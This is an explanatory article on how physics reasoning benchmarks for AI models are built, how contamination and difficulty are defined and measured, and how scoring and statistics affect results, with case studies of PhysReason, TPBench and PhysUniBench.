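# Physics Reasoning Benchmarks for AI: How They Are Built, Whether Models Have Seen the Source Papers, and How Difficulty Is Set and Checked

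## What a physics benchmark measures and what can distort its score

A physics reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of physics problems with known answers, which researchers use to compare how well AI models derive and calculate. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from a huge body of text, including textbooks and journal papers, and then write text. Physics suits this kind of test because a long chain of reasoning often ends in one formula or number that someone can check. However, benchmark scores cover only a late stage of a physicist's work. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, a benchmark of calculations from current research, point out that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only after building a theory and finding a question worth asking of it.

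### From a problem to a score

A benchmark consists of problems, reference solutions, a grader and a scoring rule. All four can be illustrated with one problem from *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 500 problems up to Physics Olympiad level. Three identical balls, each of weight P, touch one another on a smooth table, and a rope holds them together at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top. The solver has to find the tension T in the rope.

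The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from the top ball to any lower ball makes an angle θ with the vertical, where tan θ = 1/√2. Three equal contact forces N support the top ball's weight P, so 3N cos θ = P. The top ball therefore pushes each lower ball outward with a force of N sin θ = (P/3) tan θ = P/(3√2). The rope, with tension T, leaves each lower ball along two sides of an equilateral triangle and pulls it inward with a force of 2T cos 30° = √3 T. Setting the two forces equal gives T = P/(3√6), about 0.14P.

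The reference solution, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct, is √6P/18, which equals P/(3√6) (multiply the top and bottom by √6). The grader is the program, AI model or person that decides whether an answer matches. PHYBench's grader is a program that converts both formulas into trees of symbols and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The scoring rule gives 100 points for an exact match and otherwise 60 − 100r, where r is the number of edits divided by the size of the reference tree, with a minimum score of zero. A formula that needs edits equal to a tenth of the reference tree's size gets 50 points. Qiu and colleagues also report accuracy, which counts each answer as simply right or wrong.

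A zero on a benchmark problem can come from a model error, a benchmark error or a grader error. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound problem, and only errors of this kind are evidence of how well the model does physics. A benchmark error is a defect in the problem or its reference solution, and a grader error is a right answer marked wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a grader error in PHYBench when they had physicists re-grade six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered P/(3√6), but the grading program gave it zero on both measures, although PHYBench's rules accept every equivalent form.

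Other benchmarks use other graders. Chandra and colleagues avoided comparing formulas by adding numerical values to their problems. One problem originally called for a formula for the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) turn into photons inside a solid; the final version supplies a coupling strength, a frequency and a velocity, and the answer is a number. Such problems must state every convention, because an unspecified factor of two would make two different numbers correct. *HiPhO* (2025), a benchmark of high-school Olympiad papers, uses the official marking schemes and compares the total with the medal thresholds. Because these schemes award marks for intermediate steps, a model can get a respectable score without finishing many problems.

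### Where the problems come from

Some benchmarks take their problems from exams, textbooks and competitions. *SeePhys* (2025) draws on Cambridge school exams, undergraduate courses, the International Physics Olympiad and doctoral qualifying exams at American universities. HiPhO has 360 problems from 13 Olympiad-level exam papers from 2024 and 2025. Such problems come with official answers and often with human results for comparison, but many are also on the web. Qiu and colleagues tried to avoid this by having 178 physics students at Peking University adapt exercises, some of them public, into problems that would be hard to find with a direct web search. They then gave 757 reviewed problems to 81 students and kept 500.

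Physicists can also contribute unpublished work. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 57 problems, from undergraduate to research level, that appear in no public collection. This approach takes expert time, which is why the sets are small.

Recent papers are a steadier source of problems, but their answers are already published. *PHYRD* (2026) contains 63 problems on deriving published results and 43 in which the theoretical conditions differ from those in the source paper (the paper a problem comes from). For TheoPhysEval, some contributors drew on their unpublished research notes, but more took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed its parameters so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

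### What the training text contained

A benchmark is contaminated when it overlaps with a model's training data in a way that can raise the score without better reasoning. There are three degrees of overlap. With *item exposure*, the training data contained the problem and its answer, so the model can answer from recall. With *source exposure*, the data contained the source paper, including the result, but not the benchmark's wording. With *method exposure*, the data contained only the techniques needed to solve the problem.

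Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) draw these distinctions within a larger taxonomy in *Benchmark Contamination*. Keeping the test problems private prevents only item exposure. If a private problem is built on a public paper, its source is already in the training data when the problem is written. According to *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, full exposure of questions and answers does the most damage but is comparatively easy to detect, while exposure to related content does less damage and is much harder to detect. Memorised material can also reach a model indirectly, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes, when a large model that has memorised a document writes practice problems and a smaller model trains on them.

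How much a model benefits from having seen the source paper depends on the problem. If the task is to derive the paper's own result, the model can recall the formula and write a derivation to fit it. If the problem changes the paper's conditions, the remembered formula is wrong, but the model can still use the paper's method.

Whether method exposure is a fault at all is much less clear. A physicist who had read nothing could not solve a research problem either, and graduate students learn the trade largely by reworking published calculations. Angulo and colleagues put the general principle well: prior access becomes contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some route other than the claimed capability. So it depends on the claim. Knowing the literature is part of "can carry out research calculations as a trained physicist does", whereas for "can reason from first principles"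 it is a confounder. Chandra and colleagues see no reason for a physicist with an AI assistant to block its access to papers, and they tested their agents both with web search and without it. (A test without web search or the source paper is called closed book. It also rules out a separate problem, that a model with a browser may simply find the answer during the test.)

Method exposure becomes a more serious concern when a model knows a type of problem so well that it reproduces the usual solution without attending to the case at hand. Angulo and colleagues propose testing for this by deciding in advance on changes to the problem that leave the physics alone, such as new names, new numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and comparing scores before and after. A drop larger than chance would explain is evidence that the model was relying on the usual solution.

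*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating method exposure. Its 21 multiple-choice questions on relative motion had never been online, but they cover textbook physics. In December 2025 and January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash answered 97% correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 89%, and GPT-5.2 73% with its reasoning mode off (about 85% with it on). The average for 267 first-year physics students was 62%. Recall of the questions cannot explain the models' scores. Training on many similar questions might, and whether that counts against the models depends on the claim the scores are used to support.

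### Three meanings of "difficult"

People who call a benchmark hard may have any of three quantities in mind.

*Expert effort* is the time or skill a human specialist needs to solve a problem. It depends a good deal on the specialist's field. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert without AI could solve one of their typical problems in a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring fields would take considerably longer.

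*Derivation length* is the number of steps in a solution, such as applying a law or solving an equation. The count depends on how finely someone divides the steps, and a short derivation may require an idea that is hard to find.

*Model failure rate* is the share of attempts that current models get wrong. It is easy to measure, and some benchmark builders select for it directly by discarding every problem that chosen models solve, which is called adversarial filtering. But the rate depends on which models are tested and when. In April 2025 the best model on PHYBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.9%, against 61.9% for physics students. By September 2026 three newer models scored 88% to 90% on the 87 problems that Ansari and colleagues kept from a sample of 100, though the repaired grading accounts for a large part of that rise. Defects in the materials also affect the failure rate. A problem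 with a wrong reference solution looks extremely hard, and adversarial filtering will tend to keep it.

Problems that are harder for students are sometimes harder for models too. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on textbook problems labelled easy, medium or hard for students. The model's probability of solving a problem fell by 0.51 from easy to medium and by a further 0.27 from medium to hard.

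In the quantum field theory study, long calculations were a bigger obstacle than advanced topics for a small model with 7 billion parameters. In the easiest set, the model solved 49% of attempts at postgraduate problems but only 33% at advanced undergraduate ones. The reference solutions for the postgraduate problems were about a fifth shorter. Across the easy, medium and hard sets, the average derivation grew from 36 lines to 48 to 75, and accuracy fell from 39% to 27% to 0.3%. This evidence is limited because AI models wrote the problems, and each problem in the hard set combines several tasks, which makes it longer by design. *EngTrace* (2025) found a similar but weaker pattern in engineering. Derivation length separated the models more clearly than the difficulty levels did, and each extra milestone in the solution raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth.

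An individual question can be easy for students and hard for a model, or vice versa. In the relative-motion test, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat moves along it, and the question is whether the drone's speed is greater when measured from the boat. About 85% of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 got it wrong in all 30 attempts because it misread the drawing as showing the drone moving partly along the river, though its physics was otherwise correct. Only 31% of the students could say how a pendulum moves in free fall, while both Gemini models were right every time.

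Human judgement looks like the safer basis for a difficulty label that lasts. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) found that human difficulty labels for mathematics and coding problems stayed informative as a model improved in training, while estimates based on model performance became less reliable.

### Repeated attempts and small samples

A model can give different answers to the same problem on different attempts, so testers often run each problem several times. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. Suppose two models each make four attempts at four problems:

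| | Model A, correct attempts | Model B, correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Problem 2 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Problem 3 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Problem 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| mean@4 | 8/16 = 50% | 8/16 = 50% |
| pass@4 | 3/4 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% |

Model A can solve more of the problems, but Model B is more consistent on those it can solve. Mean@4 is the more relevant score for someone who will run the model once and use the answer. Pass@4 matters to someone who can recognise a right answer among four, though in physics recognising it may take as much work as doing the calculation.

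*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) gives a formula for estimating pass@k when testers have made more than k attempts. With c correct answers in n attempts, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. For Problem 3, Model A had one success in four attempts. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain no success, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%. The simpler calculation, 1 − (3/4)², gives 44%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. Chen's formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

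Repeated attempts at the same problems don't reduce the other source of chance, which is the choice of problems. Fifty problems are a sample of the similar problems someone might have written, and another fifty would give a different score. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy p on N problems is p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/N). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this interval fails on small benchmarks. For 49 correct out of 50 it runs from 94% to an impossible 102%, and for 50 out of 50 it has zero width, which would mean that a perfect score left no uncertainty. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is roughly 90% to almost 100% for 49 out of 50, and roughly 81% to 97% for 46 out of 50.

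GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got those scores on TheoPhysEval in October 2026, with web search allowed and one run each. The intervals overlap heavily, but both models faced the same problems, so comparing their results problem by problem is fairer. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, plus three more. If the two were equally able, three differences would all favor the same model a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that Astra is better.

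HiPhO's 519 subquestions give a less precise score than 519 separate problems would, because a model that gets one part of a problem right is more likely to get the other parts right. An interval of this kind also does not account for faulty materials. On a 50-problem test, a single wrong reference solution can move the score by two percentage points. Few benchmark papers report an interval at all. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that statistical testing was rare. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 16% of the benchmarks in that review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

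## PhysReason: measuring difficulty by the number of solution steps

Derivation length is the easiest kind of difficulty to build into a benchmark, because anyone with a worked solution can count its steps. *PhysReason* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses step counts to help sort 1,200 problems into levels. The team started with more than 20,000 public problems, mainly from university entrance exams in China and India, Chinese mock exams and the International Physics Olympiad, and dropped any whose answer they could find in a five-minute Google search. This filter is weak protection against contamination, because some of the exam papers date from 2008 and a model may have trained on pages that a quick search misses.

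### How PhysReason counts and scores steps

Every step in a PhysReason solution contains at least one formula. For each step, annotators recorded the theorem used, the quantity being solved for, the formula and any resulting value. The problems fall into four groups of 300. Knowledge problems only require applying basic theorems directly. The rest are easy (up to 5 steps and 5 minutes of a student's time), medium (up to 10 steps and 15 minutes) or hard (anything longer).

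The reference solutions average 3.3 steps for knowledge problems, 5.0 for easy ones, 8.4 for medium and 15.6 for hard. Most of this rise follows from how Zhang and colleagues defined the levels, though they take it as support for those levels. They also can't have applied their step limits strictly. Easy problems have a limit of five steps, so an average of 5.0 would mean that almost all of them have exactly five, yet the paper's own example has four.

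In that example, a ball A of mass m hangs from a string of length L. Someone pulls it aside and lets go, and at its lowest point it hits an identical ball B at speed v and sticks to it. The solver has to find the release height H, the tension F in the string just before the collision, and the mechanical energy ΔE lost in the collision. The reference solution has one step for H, one for F and two for ΔE.

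PhysReason's answer-level score weights each part of a problem by its number of solution steps. A model that gets only H and F right earns 50%, because those parts account for two of the four steps. Its subquestion accuracy would be 67%, because it got two of the three parts right, and its whole-problem accuracy would be zero.

PhysReason also scores each step. An AI model (DeepSeek-V3) searches the response for the passage that corresponds to each reference step, then gives half the credit for the formula and half for the value. It also finds the first wrong step and classifies the error as one of seven types. In one problem, a car stops while a 6 m line of children crosses a 6 m wide road at 0.5 m/s. The tested model divided the width of the road by the speed and got a crossing time of 12 s, but the last child has to walk 12 m, which takes 24 s. The grader classed this as an error in analysing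 the physical conditions, and the error carried over into the next step.

Zhang and colleagues checked the grader against 1,000 responses they had annotated by hand. The grader found the first wrong step 98% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 found it 34% of the time when asked directly, without the step-by-step procedure.

### Scores from early 2025

All 15 models in the full test scored lower at each higher difficulty level. The table gives answer-level scores for three of them, as of February 2025. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are useful mainly for showing how performance falls as difficulty rises.

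| Level | Average steps | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3.3 | 75% | 71% | 51% |
| Easy | 5.0 | 65% | 67% | 34% |
| Medium | 8.4 | 55% | 45% | 23% |
| Hard | 15.6 | 32% | 30% | 11% |

Step-level scores were higher but also fell as problems got harder. DeepSeek-R1's score went from 86% on knowledge problems to 51.5% on hard ones, so it often did part of a long solution correctly before making a mistake.

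Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to models failing to stay accurate over many consecutive steps. This is plausible, but the levels also differ in other ways. Hard problems take students longer and use more theorems, and their statements are about twice as long as those of knowledge problems. Diagrams, which accompany 81% of the problems, are another complication, since DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high had to rely on captions written by another AI model.

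### A simple model of long solutions

If a solution has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole solution right with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.98, the model solves 90% of 5-step problems and 74% of 15-step problems. With q = 0.95, it solves 77% and 46%. Small differences in q therefore matter much more in long problems, and a model needs a q of about 0.993 to solve 90% of 15-step problems.

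With q = 0.925, the formula predicts scores of 77%, 68%, 52% and 30% for the four average step counts, all within three points of DeepSeek-R1's actual scores. It does not fit GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o's 51% on knowledge problems implies a q of about 0.81, which predicts 4% on the hard problems, but the model scored 11%.

Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since a model can earn credit for a short first part of a long problem. Averaging also contributes, because hard problems vary in length, and under the formula the shorter ones raise the average by more than the longer ones lower it. PhysReason's published averages are therefore only a rough test of the formula.

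The formula's main weakness is the assumption that errors are independent. In practice they cluster, because a model that misreads a problem will get many steps wrong. In an extreme case, where a model gets 95% of all steps right and all its errors fall in the 5% of problems it misreads, it solves 95% of problems however many steps they have. The formula predicts 46% for 15-step problems.

A milder version of the same effect could explain GPT-4o's scores. Suppose q is 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.85 on the other half. Average accuracy is then 70% at 5 steps and 47% at 15. A single q calculated from the 5-step result would predict 34% at 15 steps. The model would seem to become more reliable on longer problems, though only the mix of problems it still solves has changed.

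Models also check their own work. If a model makes an error in 5% of steps but catches and repairs 60% of those errors, its effective q rises from 0.95 to 0.98, and its success rate at 15 steps rises from 46% to 74%. The models of early 2025 were not good at correcting their own errors. When Zhang and colleagues showed four of them their earlier solutions and let them try again, scores on a 200-problem subset fell by four to five points. Scores rose by two to seven points when the models also received an analysis of their first error, but that analysis relied on the reference solution, which a model doesn't have in ordinary use.

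Steps also differ in difficulty. A model that has a 99.5% chance of getting each line right will complete a routine twenty-line derivation about 90% of the time, but it will complete a two-line solution at most 50% of the time if that solution depends on an idea it finds only half the time. A standard example of such an idea comes from calculating the force on a point charge Q at a distance d from a grounded metal plane. A solver who thinks of replacing the plane with an opposite charge at the mirror-image position can write down F = Q²/(16πε₀d²) almost at once. Without that idea, the solver has to work out how charge spreads over the plane and integrate the force it exerts on Q.

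Finally, the reference solution is only one way to reach the answer. PhysReason's example of a hard problem includes a head-on elastic collision between two equal masses. The 14-step solution uses three steps for the collision (conserve momentum, conserve energy and solve the two equations), but a student who remembers that equal masses swap velocities needs only one.

### The same solution in four steps or twelve

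Even a single route can be divided into different numbers of steps. Here is the reference solution to the two-ball problem, with each of its four steps divided into three. The speed of the joined balls after the collision is v′.

| Four steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|
| 1. Energy conservation gives H = v²/2g | 1. Energy at release: mgH |
| | 2. Energy at the lowest point: ½mv² |
| | 3. Set them equal: H = v²/2g |
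| 2. Newton's second law gives F = mg + mv²/L | 4. Upward acceleration at the lowest point: v²/L |
| | 5. Net upward force: F − mg |
| | 6. Force equals mass times acceleration: F = mg + mv²/L |
| 3. Momentum conservation gives v′ = v/2 | 7. Momentum before the collision: mv |
| | 8. Momentum after it: 2mv′ |
| | 9. Set them equal: v′ = v/2 |
| 4. The loss of kinetic energy is ΔE = ¼mv² | 10. Kinetic energy before the collision: ½mv² |
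| | 11. Kinetic energy after it: ½(2m)(v/2)² = ¼mv² |
| | 12. Subtract: ΔE = ¼mv² |

All twelve of the finer steps contain a formula, so both versions satisfy PhysReason's definition of a step. By step count alone, the problem is easy in the first version and hard in the second. A model's reliability per step, q, also depends on the size of a step. If a model solves this problem 90% of the time, its q is 0.974 with four steps and 0.991 with twelve.

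PhysReason's annotators did not always divide solutions into steps in the same way. In the two-ball solution, they stated and solved each equation in a single step. The solution to the medium example, a problem about gas in a cylinder, has seven steps, but twice the annotators wrote an equation in one step and solved it in another. If they had divided it like the two-ball solution, it would have five steps, which is within the limit for an easy problem.

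Comparing step counts between benchmarks is even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues contrast PhysReason's average of 8.1 steps with 2.8 for SciBench, a collection of university-level problems. But SciBench's solutions average 316 tokens (words or pieces of words), while PhysReason's easy solutions average 242 tokens over 5.0 steps, so a SciBench step is, on average, more than twice as long as a step in those easy solutions.

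### Graphs, interventions and formulas

A list of steps also doesn't show which steps depend on which. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turns each solution into a graph of formulas, with arrows from each formula to those that follow directly from it. The problems come from a published collection of doctoral qualifying exams. An AI model builds the graphs and leaves out routine algebra. This makes counting steps somewhat less arbitrary, though the model still has to decide which formulas are essential.

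To grade a response, a program compares its formulas with those in the graph. It replaces all but one variable in both formulas with random numbers, solves for the remaining variable and checks that the solutions agree. A response that matches a formula also gets credit for everything that formula depends on, so a model loses no points for skipping steps on the way to a correct result. The score is the share of formulas credited. In the two-ball problem, a response containing only ΔE = ¼mv² would also get credit for v′ = v/2, but not for H or F.

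This rule can give too much credit. One of the paper's sample problems gives a radial electric field, E = Ae^(−br)/r, and requires the charge density and the total charge Q. The graph has 24 formulas, and the last one, Q = 0, depends on all the others. Under the published rule, a response of only "Q = 0" therefore gets full marks. The formatting instruction stored with that part also reveals the answer.

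The sample also contains an error in its reference solution, which puts a point charge at the origin. The flux of the stated field through a small sphere of radius r is 4πAre^(−br), which shrinks to zero with r, so there is no point charge. (The reference density would be right for a field with r² in place of r.) The mistake enters at the twelfth formula, which does not follow from the earlier ones. The graph shows which earlier formulas each formula is supposed to follow from, but someone still has to check the physics. PRISM-Physics is one of the six benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues re-graded in 2026.

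Zhao and colleagues also compared their scores with those of human experts on 70 problems. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.35, compared with 0.29 for an AI judge that marked each response simply right or wrong and 0.21 for PhysReason's step-level method. The 0.21 seems low given the 98% that Zhang and colleagues reported, but their figure was for locating the first error, on their own problems. Matching steps by the similarity of their text also has problems. De Curtò, de Zarzà and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Reasoning Capabilities in Foundation Models*, used this method on 79 problems in eight fields and found only a weak correlation with correct final answers, of 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.10 for Qwen3. They suspect that Qwen3 takes shortcuts instead of reasoning explicitly. Another possible explanation is that a correct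 solution by a different route doesn't read like the reference.

Zhao and colleagues rate difficulty by adding three scores. An AI model supplies two of them, for conceptual depth and for the amount of calculation. The third measures the shape of the graph. They arrange the formulas in layers, take the logarithm of the number of formulas in each layer, and add the results. A straight chain has one formula in each layer, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so a chain of twenty formulas scores zero, just like a chain of two. In the two-ball problem, H, F and v′ do not depend on one another, so they form a layer of three and the total is ln 3, or about 1.1. This measure rates a school exercise with three separate parts as more complex than a twenty-line derivation in a single chain. The other two scores may compensate, but then the difficulty label depends mostly on an AI model's judgement.

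In October 2025, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting got 38% of final answers right on the easy problems in PRISM-Physics and 22% on the hard ones. GPT-5's step-level score fell less, from 58% to 50%.

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty by counting actions instead of formulas. The benchmark puts a model in a physics simulator with 105 scenes, where it has to push objects, let time run and take measurements before answering. A scene is easy if the reference procedure needs at most three interventions. It is hard if the procedure needs more than three and a later action depends on an earlier observation, such as when a model keeps adjusting a ramp to find the angle at which a block starts to slide.

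In scenes that involve one physical concept, the count worked as expected, with GPT-5.5 scoring 81% on easy scenes and 37% on hard ones. In scenes that combine several concepts, GPT-5.5 scored 42% on easy scenes and 67% on hard ones, and none of the seven models did worse on the hard scenes than on the easy ones. Chan and colleagues conclude that the length of a procedure and the number of concepts are separate kinds of difficulty. That might explain why length has a weak effect, but not why the effect reversed, because both groups combine several concepts. The reversal may be due to the choice of scenes, since each group has only 15. Grading may also have contributed, since the researchers' rules for accepting equivalent answers overturned 150 failing grades across 33 scenes.

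*Infinite Problem Generator* (Sharan, Hebbale and Kumar, 2026) measures difficulty by the number of distinct formulas in the solution. The system starts with 165 textbook problems in mechanics and has an AI model write variations, each with a short program that solves it by calling formulas from a library. Each formula counts once, however often the solution uses it, so splitting the algebra into more steps doesn't change the count. But a long calculation that keeps applying the same law gets a low difficulty score.

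The paper reports that the number of formulas explains about 95% of the variation in the length of the solution code (R² ≈ 0.95), and it proposes code length as a measure of difficulty. The correlation is close to automatic, because each extra formula adds a function call and more lines around it. The paper does not test whether people or models fail more often on problems with more formulas, which a measure of difficulty would have to predict.

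### Requiring a minimum number of steps

A minimum solution length also screens out many of the trivial questions that AI models readily write. Sharan and colleagues discarded 80 of 1,415 generated problems for using fewer than two formulas. The Test of Time study, which looks for contamination by comparing questions from papers of different dates, required its AI-written questions to have more than five intermediate steps and then pass a check by hand.

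A checker can confirm that the written solution to such a question has at least six steps, that each step is valid, and that the answer is right. Confirming that the question *needs* six steps is much harder, because the checker would have to rule out every shorter solution. Several physicists could attempt the question without seeing the solution, which might reveal a shortcut but could not prove that none exists.

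An AI model can also meet the requirement without making the physics harder, either by dividing the steps more finely, as in the twelve-step version of the two-ball problem, or by combining easy, largely unrelated calculations. A model that remembers the result from the source paper can skip the derivation, however long it is.

Questions with longer solutions are also more likely to be defective. An AI judge that reviewed Sharan and colleagues' problems found over 99% of those with two or three formulas to be valid. Among those with four or more, about 15% had a mismatch between the problem and its solution, typically because the solution reached correct intermediate values but never connected them to the quantity the problem asked for. A minimum-step rule on its own could therefore make a benchmark look harder partly by including more broken questions. The most valuable part of the hand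 check is judging whether the answer is right, which doesn't require counting steps.

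## TPBench and PhysUniBench: difficulty set by experts and difficulty set by model failures

Instead of counting steps, a benchmark builder can ask a physicist how hard a problem is, or run a model on it and count the failures. Chung and colleagues relied on physicists' judgement for the 57 theoretical physics problems in TPBench. For *PhysUniBench*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,304 undergraduate problems, each with a diagram, by difficulty using one AI model's failures.

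### TPBench: levels from the stages of a physicist's training

Chung and colleagues sorted their problems by the career stage at which a physicist would meet them. Problems at levels 1 to 4 could appear in homework or an exam, from easy undergraduate courses to graduate ones. Level 5 ("research") problems could be non-trivial steps in a published paper, though the team thinks a good graduate student could readily solve most of them.

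One TPBench problem comes from cosmology. Galaxies form inside clumps of dark matter called halos, and the halos' bias measures how strongly their density responds to the density of matter. The problem defines a simulated halo density n = n̄ max(0, 1 + bδ), where δ, the local excess of matter, is a Gaussian variable with variance σ². The solver has to find the bias of these simulated halos.

For positive b, n rises with slope n̄b wherever it is above zero. It is above zero with probability Φ, the cumulative normal distribution at 1/(bσ), so the average slope is n̄bΦ. The average density is n̄(Φ + bσφ), where φ is the normal density at the same point. Dividing the average slope by the average density gives a bias of bΦ/(Φ + bσφ), or about 0.78b when bσ = 1. The hard part is knowing what cosmologists mean by bias, which the problem doesn't define. If difficulty were judged by the number of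 steps, the problem would be rated easy.

To keep the problems new, Chung and colleagues wrote almost half of them for the benchmark, including most of those at levels 3 to 5. The others came from their course material and, in a few cases, from very recent papers. The team reworded problems so that a web search would not find the answers. They also tried OpenAI's search agent, Deep Research, on some of the research problems, and it solved none. They published ten problems and kept the rest private.

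These measures work better against item exposure than against source exposure. A footnote in a published paper already gives the answer to one level 5 problem, though without the derivation. Another problem resembled a long textbook derivation of the geometry around a rotating black hole. In one attempt, o3-mini recognised it and wrote down the answer, and referred to a lengthy calculation without showing it.

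The table shows average accuracy over five attempts in February 2025.

| Level | Problems | o3-mini (high) | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 (high) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Easy undergraduate | 8 | 97% | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| 2. Undergraduate | 13 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 86% |
| 3. Easy graduate | 11 | 87% | 76% | 76% | 25% |
| 4. Graduate | 14 | 57% | 49% | 34% | 9% |
| 5. Research | 11 | 15% | 7% | 18% | 0% |

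Above level 2, accuracy fell with each level for all ten models tested, until it reached zero. From level 1 to level 2, it rose for seven of the ten. This rise probably means little, because level 1 has only eight problems. Chung and colleagues' best-of-five scores imply that o1 failed one of the eight in all five attempts, which accounts for five of its six wrong answers at that level.

The fall in model accuracy from level 2 to level 5 is decent evidence that the difficulty labels are sound, because Chung and colleagues did not choose problems to reach a particular error rate. They had also finished most of the problems before o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came out. However, the levels also differ in subject. The harder problems are mostly in cosmology and high-energy theory, while the easier ones cover mechanics, electromagnetism and other fields.

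### PhysUniBench: levels from sixteen attempts by one model

Wang and colleagues collected undergraduate problems in English and Chinese from textbooks, exams, exercises and competitions. They then let two AI models do most of the sorting:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that can read images, answered every question 16 times. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference solution.
2. The team discarded every question that Qwen got right all 16 times.
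3. Questions that Qwen got right only some of the time formed the open-ended set of 2,057. The team ranked them by Qwen's accuracy and cut the ranking into five levels of roughly equal size.
4. Questions that Qwen never got right became the multiple-choice set of 1,247. Each has four options: the correct answer and three of Qwen's own wrong answers, picked at random.
5. Qwen tried the multiple-choice versions another 16 times, and its accuracy determined their levels.

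PhysUniBench's levels therefore rank questions by how difficult they were for Qwen. Level 3 is the middle fifth of the questions left after filtering, and a different model or pool of questions would move the boundaries. Multiple-choice and open-ended questions also have separate scales. A level 1 multiple-choice question is one that Qwen never solved in its open-ended form, so it may well be harder than a level 5 open-ended question.

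With sixteen attempts per question, the sorting still depends a fair amount on chance. If Qwen solves a question 95% of the time, it has a 56% chance of failing at least once, which is enough to keep the question in the benchmark. A question it solves 10% of the time has a 19% chance of sixteen straight failures, which puts it among those the model supposedly cannot solve.

The published accuracies, as of February 2026, include these:

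| Level | GPT-5.2, open-ended | GPT-5, open-ended | GPT-5, multiple-choice | Qwen, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 71% | 72% | 61% |
| 2 | 67% | 59% | 68% | 45% |
| 3 | 58% | 52% | 64% | 32% |
| 4 | 49% | 47% | 56% | 17% |
| 5 | 42% | 40% | 59% | 11% |

On the open-ended questions, accuracy fell with each increase in level for all ten models, eight of which had no part in building the benchmark. The multiple-choice levels predicted accuracy less well. GPT-5 did slightly better at level 5 than at level 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 24% and 30% at every level, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini got 43% of the open-ended questions right, so its low multiple-choice scores may be due to a fault in how the grader read its answers.

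Qwen's 11% at level 5 is far below guessing. This makes sense because the wrong options are mistakes Qwen made earlier. The level of a multiple-choice question therefore partly measures how likely Qwen is to choose its own mistakes, which matters less for other models.

Questions with wrong reference solutions are also likely to end up in the multiple-choice set, because Qwen will usually score zero out of 16 on them. When such a question is converted to multiple choice, a correct answer from Qwen that was marked wrong may become a distractor. A model that solves the problem correctly will then pick that option and lose the point.

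Wang and colleagues describe the problems as human-verified but give no error rate. GPT-5 got 73% of the Chinese multiple-choice questions right but only 44% of the English ones, and the gap was just as wide within mechanics (75% against 43%). GPT-4o's overall gap was only 8 points. The Chinese and English sets contain different problems, so the English ones may be harder. A larger share of defective English questions would also produce this pattern, because defects would lower strong models' scores the most.

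Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen as the judge of GPT-5.2's open-ended answers, the score rose from 58% to 65.5%, so the two judges disagreed on at least 7% of the answers. Accuracy fell with each increase in difficulty level under both judges, but GPT-4o's verdicts also set the levels, so its mistakes could have put individual questions at the wrong level.

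### Why builders filter, and how two well-known benchmarks did it

PhysUniBench removes only the problems that its model always solves. Full adversarial filtering goes further and keeps only the problems that the chosen models fail, and there is a good practical argument for it. A problem that every current model solves adds the same point to every score, so it doesn't help compare models, but someone still has to review it and pay to run it. Filtering with a few model attempts costs little compared with an hour of a physicist's time.

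*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. Its 2,500 public questions cover over a hundred subjects, including physics, and come from almost 1,000 contributors, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. Before a question could be submitted, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried to answer it, as did o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images. Every model had to fail a question with an exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since that could be luck. The system logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

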